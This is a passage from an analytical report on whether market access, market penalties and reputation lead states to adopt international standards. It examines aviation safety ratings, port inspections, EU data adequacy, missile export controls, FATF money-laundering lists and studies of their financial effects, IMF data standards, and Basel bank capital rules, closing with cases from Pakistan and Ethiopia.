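Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic believe that the pressure works. The FAA found deficiencies in two-thirds of the authorities it first assessed, whereas 90% of rated countries were in Category 1 by 2022. This comparison overstates the programme's success, because since 2013 the FAA has dropped countries with no recent American service from its ratings. A report adopted by the Commission called the EU list "an efficient dissuasive measure" (quoted in AeroSafety World, 2010). Yet the list banned all airlines from 15 countries in November 2009 and, by Travel Tomorrow's count, from 16 in June 2026. Some countries recovered during that time and others took their place. The total also leaves out governments that improved their oversight in time to avoid a ban, which is the effect the Commission emphasises.

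### Port inspections

Shipowners can escape a strict government by registering their ships elsewhere, which is why Bradford gives shipping as an example of a regulatory target that can move. But the ships must still call at the ports where customers take delivery, so the countries they visit, known as port states, inspect foreign ships. IMO's *Port State Control* calls these inspections a "second line of defence" behind the state where the ship is registered. Nine regional agreements coordinate them. Inspectors check a ship's certificates, condition and crew against IMO's conventions, and can detain it if they find serious faults.

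Shipowners could try to avoid a convention by choosing the flag of a state that has not ratified it. IMO's main conventions prevent this with a clause that forbids "more favourable treatment" of ships from non-parties. RISK4SEA's *Ships of Non-Parties* reproduces IMO's instructions to inspectors, which call for equivalent inspections and an equivalent level of safety. Port states write the clause into their own law, as Britain did in *The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 1995*. Ship Inspection's *What is the “no more favourable treatment” rule?* gives the example of IMO's air pollution rules, which a ship must meet to pass inspection in a port that applies them, even if its flag state never ratified them.

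Lo Piccolo's *What is the “no more favourable treatment” clause* explains that the clause is meant to protect ratifying countries' ships from cheaper competitors. In the model, the clause lowers C, because a state that ratifies loses less business to states with laxer rules. Its effect on flag states outside a convention is less clear. Their shipowners have to comply anyway, which removes most of the advantage of staying out, but a ship that meets the standards can trade whether or not its government ratifies. Ratification mainly spares the owner some trouble, because only a party to the convention can issue the certificates that inspectors expect.

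IMO says that inspections can be extremely effective, but it is judging the enforcement of its own rules. Even a large fall in the number of unsafe ships would show only that owners comply, not whether flag states had changed their laws.

### Treaty duty or market pressure?

Almost every state belongs to ICAO, so researchers have hardly any non-members to compare with members, but they can compare the same state at different times. A state's duty under the Chicago Convention is the same before and after an FAA downgrade, so if it repairs its oversight only afterwards, the duty alone cannot explain the change. Mexico's four-month recovery is hard to explain except as a response to its downgrade. The FAA's early results also suggest that the duty alone is not enough, because two-thirds of the authorities it assessed were falling short about fifty years after governments signed the convention.

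However, besides limiting access, a downgrade embarrasses the government, and since 2022 it has come with a corrective plan from the FAA, which can also provide technical help by agreement. ICAO's own audits may account for part of the improvement. Thailand had no American routes to lose, so any reform there would have to come from embarrassment or concern about other markets.

The treaty also makes the pressure easier to apply. Because the FAA and the EU judge countries by standards those countries have already accepted, a government can hardly object that foreigners imposed them. It could make that objection if a market enforced the rules of a small group it had not joined. Aviation is therefore good evidence that losing access can push states to implement standards they have accepted on paper, but poor evidence that it would persuade a state to adopt a standard in the first place. The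 case of ships from states that have not ratified a convention comes closer to testing adoption, but there the direct pressure falls on shipowners.

### Data protection

No treaty obliges countries outside Europe to copy the EU's data protection law, which makes their choices more informative. The law restricts the transfer of personal data abroad, but the European Commission can lift the restriction for a whole country through an adequacy decision, a finding that the country's data protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. The Commission examines the country's law, its data regulator and its security services' access to data. It then seeks an opinion from Europe's data protection authorities and approval from the member states. It must review each decision at least every four years and can withdraw it.

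*Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2026) studied the 14 adequacy decisions that the EU granted between 2000 and 2020. It found that adequacy raised digital trade between the EU and the approved countries by 7–9% compared with their non-digital trade. An earlier version, *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2023), put the increase at 6–14%. A modest gain makes sense because firms in other countries can still receive European data if they sign approved contracts. Adequacy saves firms in approved countries that paperwork and some legal risk.

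Part of the estimate could reflect which countries the EU chose. Comparing digital with non-digital trade removes growth common to both, but the EU may have favoured countries whose digital trade was already growing. *Unlocking EU Global Digital Trade* (2023), by the American technology think tank ITIF, complains that outsiders know very little about how the Commission sets its priorities. A country that copies the EU's law may therefore still have to wait for a decision.

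Approved countries also traded more with one another, though only when the United States was in the group. In a summary of the earlier version, Hoekman, Santi and colleagues attribute Argentina's gain to trade with the United States, and New Zealand's to trade with other approved countries. The United States was the most valuable partner but changed its law the least. Congress never passed a general privacy law, and the country obtained access through special arrangements for companies that signed up to privacy principles. The EU's highest court struck down two of these arrangements, in 2015 and 2020. To secure a third, President Biden issued an executive order in 2022 that limited the intelligence agencies' use of foreign data.

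These figures show how much states gain by adopting the standards, but not whether that is why they adopt them. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) cites research that found many non-European privacy laws moving closer to the EU's as governments sought market access and political favour. ITIF regards this as coercion, and has an interest in stressing the pressure over the law's attractions. If governments were instead copying EU law because it is a cheap, well-drafted template, as Bradford suggests, their laws would look much the same. A study like Perkins and Neumayer's could help separate the two explanations by checking whether the countries that sell the most digital services to Europe changed their laws first.

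### Following export controls from outside

States can also make access to technology conditional. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal association of governments, founded in 1987, that tries to limit the spread of missiles and drones. Its members follow common export guidelines and a shared list of controlled equipment, materials and software. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* lists 35 members and four non-members that the members formally recognise as following the guidelines: Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. Israel and several other non-members follow them less formally.

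A non-member follows the MTCR guidelines through its own export controls, and it generally has to do this before it can hope to join. Existing members admit new ones by consensus and consider whether the applicant already has effective controls that apply the guidelines, according to MTCR's *Membership*. Countries that export the restricted items also risk American sanctions, which US law allows and Washington has used against China, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020).

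Three of the four recognised outsiders are weak evidence for any of these motives. Cyprus, Estonia and Latvia belong to the EU, whose export-control law already requires them to control most of the items on the list. India is better evidence. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, India pledged to follow the guidelines in 2008, shortly before it received an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports. The timing suggests that the pledge was one of the conditions for access to nuclear trade, though India had other reasons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests that India may have joined the MTCR in 2016 partly to make its long-range missiles look more legitimate.

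China gained less. It agreed to follow the guidelines in 1992 but did not publish a list of controlled items until 2002. In 2004 it renewed its pledge and applied for membership. According to the Arms Control Association, China stopped selling complete missile systems and tightened its controls, but the members turned it down because Chinese entities were still supplying sensitive technology to countries such as North Korea. The members did not want to reward China for rules they thought it was not enforcing. NTI, however, describes the application as still under review.

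## Do banks and investors penalise states that fall short of a standard?

Aviation regulators can restrict access to their own skies, and the European Commission can withhold an adequacy decision. FATF controls no market, but it publishes the names of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Many officials and scholars believe that banks and investors then charge those countries more or avoid them. Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) makes the best-known statistical case for this mechanism. If Morse is right, a body with no legal power over outsiders can still make its standards expensive to ignore. Other researchers have looked for these costs, and some have not found them.

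### From evaluation to listing

FATF's members were slow to accept public lists. At first they could not even agree on a "white list" of countries with strong controls (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020, *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*). In 2000 FATF began naming uncooperative countries and territories, but it added none after 2002 and removed the last in 2006. It then suspended the scheme, largely because the World Bank and the IMF objected. The present system dates from 2010.

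A listing usually begins with a mutual evaluation, FATF's peer review of a country's laws and results. The review takes more than a year and ends in a public report (FinIntegrity, 2026). Each country undergoes a review every six years in the current round (FATF, *Handout 5th Round Procedures*). Assessors grade the country's laws against each of the 40 Recommendations and its results on 11 "immediate outcomes", such as how well it supervises banks.

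Poor grades send the country to a FATF committee, the International Co-operation Review Group. Any one of four results is enough, according to FATF's *high risk and other monitored jurisdictions*:

- the country complies only partly, or not at all, with 20 or more Recommendations;
- it does that badly on three or more of six core Recommendations, which cover making money laundering and terrorist financing crimes, freezing terrorists' assets, checking customers, keeping records and reporting suspicious transactions;
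- its effectiveness is low or moderate on nine or more of the 11 outcomes, and low on at least two;
- its effectiveness is low on six or more outcomes.

FATF's members can also nominate a country because of a specific risk, whatever its grades.

A country that fails its evaluation has a year to improve before FATF considers naming it. Under criteria announced in October 2024, FATF gives priority to its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets, up from $5 billion (FATF, 2024). It passes over the least developed countries unless it agrees that they pose a significant risk.

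Without these exemptions, the grades would put most poor countries on the list. FATF's president said in October that 84% of outcomes in the least developed countries rate low. If so, the average such country has low grades on about nine of the 11 outcomes, and six low grades are enough for referral.

If a prioritised country has not improved enough, FATF's regional review group drafts an action plan in consultation with the country's government. FATF then puts the country on the grey list. The regional groups meet the listed governments three times a year to check progress and give advice, according to FIA. Kuwait's plan has three items, one of which is to make its register of company owners accurate, while the plan for Laos has nine, including better supervision of casinos.

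A country leaves the grey list once it has completed its plan and passed an on-site visit. The four countries that left in October 2026 had been on it for between two years (Côte d'Ivoire) and four years (the Democratic Republic of the Congo). Others take longer, and FATF's *grey list* (2026) records that Haiti has missed every deadline in the plan it agreed to in June 2021, and Cameroon every deadline in the plan it agreed to in 2023.

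### The lists at the end of October 2026

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring 19 June 2026* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions. On October 30 FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, and added none, which left 18 on the grey list: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. None of the 18 is a FATF member, although FATF has listed members in the past, including Turkey. FATF said in October that it would consider further steps unless Vietnam made tangible improvements by the next plenary, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

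The black list contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, which can mean restricting financial dealings with them. For Myanmar it asks only for enhanced due diligence, meaning closer checks on customers and payments, but it will consider countermeasures if it sees no further progress by February 2027, National Law Review reports.

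FATF asks for much less against countries on the grey list. It wants banks to consider the listing when they judge risk, but it does not call for enhanced checks, and it says its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers. National rules mostly take the same approach. American law does not require enhanced checks on every customer with a link to a grey-listed country. India's central bank told the firms it regulates that FATF's notices do not stop them doing legitimate business with the countries concerned, according to Business Standard's *FATF takes four countries off grey list, retains Myanmar on high-risk list* (2026).

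Britain used to require enhanced checks for a wider group of "high risk third countries", which included those on the FATF's grey list. Since June 30, 2026, a FATF listing has triggered this requirement only if the country is on the black list, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026).

### Why a bank might still charge more or leave

Suppose an importer in Kenya owes dollars to a supplier in China. The importer's bank in Nairobi probably has no branch in the United States, so it keeps a dollar account with a larger bank that does. The larger bank, known as a correspondent bank, takes the money from that account and sends it through the American payment system. If every correspondent closed the Nairobi bank's account, the bank could no longer make ordinary dollar payments.

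American rules require a correspondent bank to assess each foreign bank that holds an account with it. The assessment must cover the foreign bank's business, the account's purpose, and how well the bank's home country controls money laundering and supervises banks. A grey listing is directly relevant to that last point, even if no law requires the correspondent to act on it.

These checks cost roughly the same for a small account as for a large one. In an invented example, the Nairobi bank's account earns the correspondent $100,000 a year and the checks cost $70,000, leaving a profit of $30,000. If a grey listing adds $50,000 of work, the correspondent loses $20,000 a year and will want to raise its fees or close the account. An account that earned $1 million would easily cover the same increase. Banks in small, poor economies should therefore suffer most.

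Case-Ruchala and Nance list several other ways a listing could hurt a country. Depositors might withdraw their money, lenders might refuse new loans, extra scrutiny might slow payments, and foreign regulators might stop the country's banks from expanding abroad. Only the withdrawal of deposits would quickly reduce the amount of foreign money already in the country, so a statistical study of that amount could miss the other effects.

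### Morse's test and a second look at it

Morse argues that FATF's lists work because investors regard FATF as a credible judge and because countries compete for capital. When FATF lists a country, investors see it as riskier than they had thought and move money elsewhere. The government then passes the missing laws to get the money back.

The study tests how listing relates to both a state's laws and its banks' foreign funding. Listed states made the financing of terrorism a crime sooner than unlisted ones, and the difference was greater where a country's banks had more business across borders. For bank funding, the study uses quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements for 2010–2015 on cross-border bank liabilities, roughly the money that foreigners have lent to a country's banks or deposited with them. It compares each country's liabilities while on a list with its liabilities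 at other times, allowing for inflation, growth, public debt and other conditions. Listing was associated with a fall of about 14% in these liabilities.

Case-Ruchala and Nance reran this second test and got the same result, then noticed how few countries it depended on. FATF had listed 47 countries in the period, but the statistical software drops any observation that lacks a figure for any control variable, and poor countries often lack figures. Only 10 of the 47 remained. For some of those 10, the remaining data covered only time on the list, which could not be compared with time off it.

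Removing the control variables barely changed the result for the original 10 countries. It also allowed the analysis to include all 47 countries, and in that larger group the effect nearly disappeared. A later version of the paper extended the data to 2020 and used a newer method designed for cases where countries join a list at different times. The table converts its results into percentages.

| Test of cross-border bank liabilities | Estimated change when listed | 95% range |
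|---|---|---|
| Original test, 10 listed countries | −15% | −22% to −7% |
| Same countries, no control variables | −14% | −21% to −6% |
| All 47 listed countries, no control variables | −3% | −6% to +1% |
| Newer method, data to 2020 | −9% | −35% to +26% |

Neither of the last two results is statistically significant, but the estimate for all 47 countries is fairly precise. It is consistent with a fall of up to 6%, but not with an average fall of 14%. The newer method's estimate is so imprecise that its range includes Morse's result, zero and a large increase, so it provides little evidence for or against Morse's finding.

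The estimate for 47 countries also has a weakness, because the test had no control variables and can only show a correlation. Case-Ruchala and Nance found that the observations missing from Morse's test came disproportionately from listed countries with large bank liabilities, and they treat this as a source of bias. A listing may also affect these countries less. If fixed checking costs drive correspondent banks away, a listing should hurt countries with little banking business and barely affect the others. That would produce a large effect in Morse's sample and a small one overall, but ten countries are too few to tell whether this happened.

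The two researchers also looked for an effect on portfolio investment, meaning foreign holdings of shares and bonds. Investors can sell these within minutes, so a reaction to FATF's lists should be easier to see. The researchers found no significant effect, with or without Morse's control variables.

### Payments and capital inflows

Studies that use other data have found larger effects. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) uses records from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. After a country was put on the grey list, the number of payments it received from abroad fell by up to 7–10%, while the number it sent did not change.

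A war or a recession would probably have reduced payments in both directions, so a fall only in payments received looks more like caution by foreigners. But the decline was more likely in payments from countries whose own controls on money laundering were weak. If markets were enforcing the standard, we would expect the sharpest reaction from banks in New York and London, which have the strictest regulators and the most to lose.

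The largest estimate comes from IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, using machine learning to choose control variables from a long list. They estimated that grey listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Foreign direct investment accounted for 3 percentage points of that, and portfolio investment for slightly less.

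This effect is very large for a list that requires so little of banks. It would exceed the loss that many countries suffer in a financial crisis. FATF lists countries whose institutions are weak or getting weaker, and some of them, like Syria and Yemen, are at war, so investors have good reasons to leave even without the listing. Control variables can correct for this only if they measure what worries investors, and no method of selecting controls can make up for a factor that nobody has measured.

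### Why the findings differ

The results disagree partly because they measure different things. Bank liabilities are a stock, the total outstanding at a given date, whereas Kida and Paetzold studied the flow of new money. For example, a country's banks might owe foreigners the equivalent of 40% of GDP and normally borrow another 4% of GDP each year. If a listing halves the new borrowing, the stock after a year is 42% of GDP instead of 44%, a difference of less than 5%. That would fit inside the range for all 47 countries. The portfolio data have the same limitation, because the IMF survey behind them records holdings.

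Case-Ruchala and Nance consider whether investors avoid listed countries without pulling money out of them. They doubt it because their charts show no general stagnation after a listing. The charts could easily miss a small effect, but they make Kida and Paetzold's figure hard to accept, because a loss of that size would be visible in the stock within a few years.

Investors may also react before the listing. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) calls it a myth that grey listing comes as a surprise, because listing follows mainly from the results of the mutual evaluation. FATF added four countries to the grey list in 2026, 17 to 20 months after their evaluation reports. A bank that reads these reports could cut its business with a country long before FATF lists it, and a study that compares the months before and after the listing would then underestimate the effect. The later version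 of Case-Ruchala and Nance's paper found no significant decline in the years before a listing, but this estimate is as imprecise as the paper's main result.

Governments anticipate listings too. Some pass the necessary laws during the year of observation and are never listed. If they do so because a listing would have hurt them badly, the countries left in the data have less to lose, and the measured effect is smaller than the effect a listing would have had on the countries that avoided it.

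Countries that FATF has never listed are also a poor comparison group, because they include most rich countries, whose banks and investors differ from Haiti's in almost every respect. A better comparison would use FATF's $10 billion threshold for the size of a country's financial sector. Some countries that fail their evaluations avoid review because they fall just below the threshold, while FATF reviews others just above it. If money left only the countries above the threshold, the listing would be the most likely cause.

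The penalty has also changed over time. FATF has redesigned its lists several times, and Britain's change in 2026 shows that national law can increase or reduce the penalty for being listed even when FATF's wording doesn't change. Studies covering 2010–2015 and 2000–2017 therefore measure somewhat different penalties.

### When governments fear a penalty that may not come

Case-Ruchala and Nance accept Morse's finding that listed states make terrorist financing a crime sooner. They also accept that officials care about the lists. But if markets hardly react to the lists, it is unclear why these governments act.

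Officials may believe in the penalty whether or not it exists. A German finance ministry official insisted that the lists created a fear of financial harm. When Nance asked for an example of the harm, the official replied, "It's simply believed." The belief may also be out of date. The lists might have frightened investors in 2000 but lost that effect as countries came to see them as political, while governments kept acting on what they had learned.

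Case-Ruchala and Nance's interviews in the industry help explain why banks might give FATF's list little attention. A head of compliance said that banks also have to consult other lists, including those from the US Treasury, the EU, the Bank of England and the UN. Banks also buy software that screens named people and companies, which is more precise than a warning about an entire country. One company demonstrated its product by tracing the people associated with a large oil and gas firm. Regulators do want the software to include FATF's list, but Case-Ruchala and Nance doubt that regulators check how much weight it carries. They interviewed only a handful of people, so the interviews suggest why the list might not affect flows of money but are weaker evidence that it doesn't.

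In the model of adoption, a government acts on the penalty it expects. With the earlier numbers, a state that has 60% of its dealings with enforcing states adopts the standard if it expects to lose more than about 12% of the value of those dealings by staying out. If we treat the estimates for bank liabilities as a rough measure of that loss, a government that expected Morse's 14% would adopt, and one that expected 3% would not. A government could therefore change its law because it overestimated the penalty.

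Such a threat takes little effort, since nobody has to carry it out, and it spares the population of the listed country. But it can weaken if a government stays on the list for years and its banks still trade normally, because that government and the neighbours watching it then have reason to fear listing less. Haiti's and Cameroon's missed deadlines might be examples of this, though both governments also have trouble carrying out reforms they may well want.

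### Laws, results and the cost to poor countries

FATF considers the lists a success. By October 2024 it had reviewed 137 jurisdictions and named 112 of them, and 85 of those (about three-quarters) had made the necessary reforms and been removed from the lists, according to FATF text on *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from Madagascar's financial intelligence unit, SAMIFIN. However, FATF helps write the action plans and judges when countries have completed them, and the count does not show how many would have reformed without being listed.

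FATF's 2022 figures show a wide gap between laws and results, which suggests that its pressure has mostly changed laws. Market enforcement could produce this pattern, because investors can see a new law but not whether the police investigate suspicious transfers. The on-site visit before removal from the grey list is meant to close the gap, but it cannot do so for the many countries that fail on effectiveness but are never listed, or for those that relax enforcement after the assessors leave.

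If banks do react, poor countries suffer much of the harm. Banks may close the accounts of a whole country or line of business instead of judging each customer, which the industry calls de-risking. A country that loses its correspondent banks has trouble paying for imports, and families who depend on money from relatives abroad pay more to receive it. Some customers turn to couriers and informal dealers, whose transfers no bank records. This undermines FATF's standards, which work best when money stays inside the formal financial system. Case-Ruchala and Nance note that many people blame the rules against money laundering for de-risking, although the evidence that the lists cause it is as thin as the evidence for market enforcement in general. The SWIFT study provides some evidence that the rules are to blame.

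FATF has taken the complaint seriously. In its grey list, it now asks countries not to disrupt remittances, humanitarian aid or the work of legitimate charities. Under its 2024 criteria, it spares most of the least developed countries, and in October 2026 it agreed to introduce tailored assessments for countries with little administrative capacity. These changes protect people who had no say in their government's failings, but they also mean that FATF now puts the least pressure on the countries where its standards work worst.

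### Lower interest rates for publishing statistics

Markets can also reward a state for meeting a standard. In 1996, after a financial crisis in Mexico caught lenders unprepared, the IMF introduced the Special Data Dissemination Standard. Subscription is voluntary for members, but a government that subscribes commits to publishing certain statistics, such as its foreign reserves and public debt, on dates it announces in advance.

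John Cady's *Does SDDS Subscription Reduce Borrowing Costs for Emerging Market Economies?* (2005) examined spreads on new foreign-currency bonds from several emerging economies. A spread is the extra interest that a government pays over the rate on a safe bond. Spreads were about a fifth lower for SDDS subscribers. A government that would otherwise pay a spread of 3 percentage points would save 0.6 points, or $6 million a year on a $1 billion bond.

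Governments may prefer to publish information when the news is good, so investors could be responding to the news rather than to the disclosure. Rachel Glennerster and Yongseok Shin dealt with part of this problem in *Does Transparency Pay?* (2008), which covered both the data standard and the publication of the IMF's reports on each economy. The timing of these reports depends largely on the IMF's schedule of regular consultations, so a government has limited freedom to wait for a good year. They found that spreads fell by 11% on average, or about $3.3 million a year on the same bond. The fall was larger in countries that had been less open before, which is consistent with investors learning something new.

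The evidence on the data standard is more consistent than the evidence on FATF's lists, probably because lenders need the data it provides. Figures on reserves and debt help them estimate whether a government will repay. Controls on money laundering are much less useful for this, and matter to a bank mainly because its regulator might punish it for handling an illicit payment. Compliance with the data standard is also easier to check from outside, because anyone with the release calendar can see when a government has missed a date.

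## Do states adopt standards for the sake of their reputation?

On January 19, 2016, three days after economic sanctions on Iran were lifted, the governor of its central bank said that Iran would move quickly to adopt the latest Basel rules on bank capital. Foreign companies wanted to do business there but saw Iran's banks as a serious weakness, and the governor hoped that a familiar rulebook would reassure them. Jones (2020), in *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries*, treats the announcement as part of a wider puzzle. The Basel Committee writes its rules for international banks with trillions of dollars in assets, yet dozens of governments with no seat on the Committee, whose banks are small and lend mostly at home, have adopted at least some of the rules.

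A state's reputation is what others believe about its conduct when they can't observe it directly. In the model of adoption, R is the gain from improving that belief. This gain overlaps with market enforcement, because investors who think better of a country may lend it more. But governments also want a good reputation among people who aren't investors, such as bank supervisors in other countries, and officials sometimes want one to help their own careers.

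### Which Basel rules outsiders adopted

The first Basel accord (1988) was 30 pages long. It sorted a bank's assets into a few classes with fixed risk weights and applied the 8% requirement to the weighted total. Basel II (2004) was more than 300 pages long and let the weights depend on outside credit ratings or a bank's own statistical models. Basel III, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, was more than 600. It required better-quality capital and added rules on liquidity, meaning a bank's ability to pay what it owes in the near future.

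The later versions of the Basel standards offer less to poor countries than to rich ones. Basel II gives regulators a great deal of extra work, but few firms in poor countries have credit ratings. Without ratings, the standard version of Basel II produces risk weights very similar to those of Basel I, according to Jones and Zeitz (2017) in *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*.

In May 2018, staff of the Bank for International Settlements and two partner institutions surveyed 100 jurisdictions outside the Basel Committee. *The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions* (Hohl, Sison and colleagues, 2018) reports the following counts.

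| Rule | Adopted a Basel version | Own domestic rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital in proportion to risk | 100 (Basel III: 60, Basel II: 10, Basel I: 30) | 0 | 0 |
| Liquidity coverage: enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress | 54 | 27 | 19 |
| Large exposures: a cap on lending to one borrower | 52 (2014 version: 14, older version: 38) | 39 | 9 |
| Leverage ratio: capital as a share of assets, ignoring risk | 16 | 4 | 80 |
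| Stable funding: limits on reliance on short-term money | 15 | 1 | 84 |

The figure of 60 for Basel III overstates how many governments chose it freely. Twenty-three of the European countries in the survey follow EU banking law, which already contains the Basel III capital rules. Of the other 77 jurisdictions, 37 had adopted the rules. The share was highest in the Middle East (9 of 11), where several countries are financial centres, and lowest in the Americas (6 of 23). Regulators in 97 of the 100 jurisdictions had changed the capital rules for some or all of their banks, usually to simplify them but sometimes to make them stricter.

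The low figure for the leverage ratio is odd, because it is one of the simplest Basel III rules and it guards against banks that understate their risks. The figure is low partly because a 3% leverage ratio requires more capital than the 8% rule only when a bank's average risk weight is below 37.5%, and in poorer countries many loans carry a weight of 100%. But 15 countries outside Europe let banks calculate risk with their own models, which is where understatement is easiest. Only six of them had adopted the leverage ratio, and none had the alternative safeguard, a floor under the models' results.

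That choice makes more sense if some regulators cared about having a regime that looks modern from abroad, as well as about safety. Hohl and colleagues write that authorities may simplify the rules for small banks but need a framework that is "perceived internationally as being sufficiently rigorous".

### Reputation and its rivals

The first large statistical study of the subject found some support for reputation. Ho (2002), in *Compliance with International Soft Law*, examined which of 107 countries had implemented the 1988 accord. Market forces explained part of the pattern, which Ho took as support for the view that states follow international law to protect their reputations. Countries that had suffered banking crises were, if anything, less likely to implement it. If governments had adopted the accord because they had learned how to protect their banks, those countries should have been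 among the keenest. (A crisis also leaves banks short of capital, so the rule would have cost them more to meet.)

Ho's most robust finding was that democracies implemented the accord more often, and a later paper with the same main title, *Compliance with International Soft Law*, confirmed it using a neural network. Foreign opinion can't easily explain this finding, because investors have as much reason to want sound banks in a dictatorship as in a democracy. The difference probably comes from domestic politics.

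Jones and Zeitz looked at how much of Basel II and III each outsider had adopted. In 2015, 71 of 100 jurisdictions reported applying at least one of the ten components of Basel II, but the average was only 3.5. For Basel III, 41 applied at least one of eight components, and the average was 1.3. The poorest countries adopted least. The Global Economic Governance Programme's *Basel standards and their widespread but selective adoption*, a summary of Jones's project at Oxford, reports that 19 of 45 low- and lower-middle-income countries had adopted nothing newer than Basel I.

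One result in Jones and Zeitz is consistent with states adopting standards for the sake of their reputation abroad. Countries with at least one bank operating in another country had adopted 1.15 more components of Basel II by 2008, and 0.76 more of Basel III by 2015, than countries with equally developed financial sectors but no bank abroad. These differences are large compared with the average numbers of components adopted, 2.1 and 1.3. Foreign ownership of banks at home made no significant difference.

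The most reliable predictor, however, was how much credit a country's financial sector provides relative to GDP. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with adopting about two more components of Basel II. Regulators apparently adopt more of the rules when the rules suit their banks, a domestic benefit that doesn't depend on foreign opinion. Jones and Zeitz describe their regressions as proofs of concept. Data for poorer countries were so scarce that they could test only a few explanations at a time, and a country with banks abroad may also have better-trained regulators.

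Research on the Basel banking standards found no link between adoption and how much capital a country's banks already held. Banks in many developing countries hold well above the Basel minimum, partly because business there is risky, and more than a third of African regulators require more than Basel does. Meeting the headline capital ratio costs these banks little, so even a small gain in reputation could justify adopting it. Most non-member countries leave out the expensive parts of the standards, which need skilled supervisors and good data.

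### Who is watching

The people a government wants to impress differ in what they want and what they can see. Politicians tend to think of foreign investors. *Basel Standards and Developing Countries* (Beck, Dafe and colleagues, 2018) reports that politicians in Ghana, Rwanda and Kenya backed the Basel rules as part of plans to build financial hubs. That is good evidence of what politicians hope for, but it doesn't show that investors lend more to a country because it has adopted Basel III. The conflicting studies of FATF's lists are a reason to doubt that investors pay close attention.

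Foreign bank supervisors have more power and better information. When a bank wants to open abroad, the host country's supervisor is supposed to check the home country's regulation against the Basel rules. If the regulation falls short, the bank may have to set up a separate local company instead of a branch. That costs more, because a branch can use money raised wherever in the group it is cheapest, while a local company has to meet the host's rules on its own. Reputation is then hard to separate from conditional access.

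South Korea and Taiwan show why the distinction between audiences matters. *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?* (Chey 2007) disputes that market forces explain their compliance with the 1988 accord. Jones and Zeitz, drawing on Chey's later book, say a major reason for adopting it was to get their banks into the markets of Committee members. Both can be true if the pressure came from foreign supervisors much more than from investors.

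The IMF and the World Bank routinely assess countries against the Basel Core Principles, a shorter and more general set of standards for supervision. They can also make reforms a condition of a loan. But they have promoted only some Basel rules, and because the standards are voluntary there were "sharp limits" to how far they could enforce convergence, according to Walter in *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response*. Global Economic Governance Programme's *Pathways to convergence and divergence*, which sets out the framework for Jones's cases, predicts little meaningful change where the two institutions push for a rule that local regulators, politicians and banks all oppose. If a loan depends on the rule, the country will probably pass it into law but not apply it.

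Regulators also care about their reputation among colleagues abroad. Officials who attend international meetings, and who may later want a senior job at an international organisation, come to see themselves as champions of best practice. Quillin, writing about the spread of the 1988 accord to more than 100 countries, calls it a standard that regulators "want to be seen to be enforcing". Following it also protects them at home. If a bank fails, a regulator who applied the international rule is easier to defend than one who wrote a better rule that didn't prevent the failure. Because the reputation at stake is the official's own, a country can end up with a rule that serves its regulators better than its banks or depositors.

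### Pakistan and Ethiopia

Jones's book covers eleven cases in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Pakistan went furthest in adopting the rules, and Ethiopia held out longest.

Pakistan's reasons for adopting the Basel banking standards changed over time, according to Naqvi's *Pakistan*. It adopted Basel I in the 1990s because the IMF and the World Bank made it a condition of their support. It chose Basel II more freely, because the government wanted to export financial services and the central bank found the new capital rules useful for forcing small banks to merge. In 2006 the governor of the State Bank of Pakistan announced that banks would move to the simpler version of Basel II in January 2008 and could use their own models from 2010.

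The 2008 financial crisis then discredited Basel II for many Pakistani regulators. The large private banks wanted to continue implementing the Basel standards because they had already paid for the systems and used compliance to show foreign supervisors and partners that they were sound enough to expand abroad. They successfully lobbied the central bank, and by 2015 Pakistan had adopted four of the eight components of Basel III. ProPakistani's *SBP Asks Banks to Undertake Basel III Reforms* (2025) reported that the central bank told banks in September 2025 to begin the second phase.

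Ethiopia's government had little use for a good reputation among foreign bankers because its banking sector, as Weis describes it in *Ethiopia*, was closed to foreign competition and dominated by state-owned banks. The government was copying the East Asian economies that had directed credit to chosen industries. Basel rules, by contrast, are designed for regulators who keep politics out of lending. Private banks were comfortable with the protection from foreign competition and had no plans to expand abroad. In January 2019, Ethiopia was the only one of the eleven cases that had adopted no part of Basel II or III, even though donors and the IMF had exposed its officials to both.

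Ethiopia changed course when it started to look for foreign capital. Mondaq's *Ethiopian Banking Regulation After Proclamation 1360/2024* explains that a new banking law opened the sector to foreign banks. The National Bank of Ethiopia's draft directive, *Equity Investment by Foreign Nationals and Foreign Owned Ethiopian Organizations in Banks* (2025), lists stronger capital, better technology and better governance among its reasons for admitting foreign shareholders. In November 2025 the central bank issued capital rules that combine Basel II and III and raise the minimum ratio from 8% to 11%, according to Addis Fortune's *NBE Updates Banking Supervision with Basel-Aligned Capital Rules* (2025). Basel III requires 8%, or 10.5% with its standard buffer.

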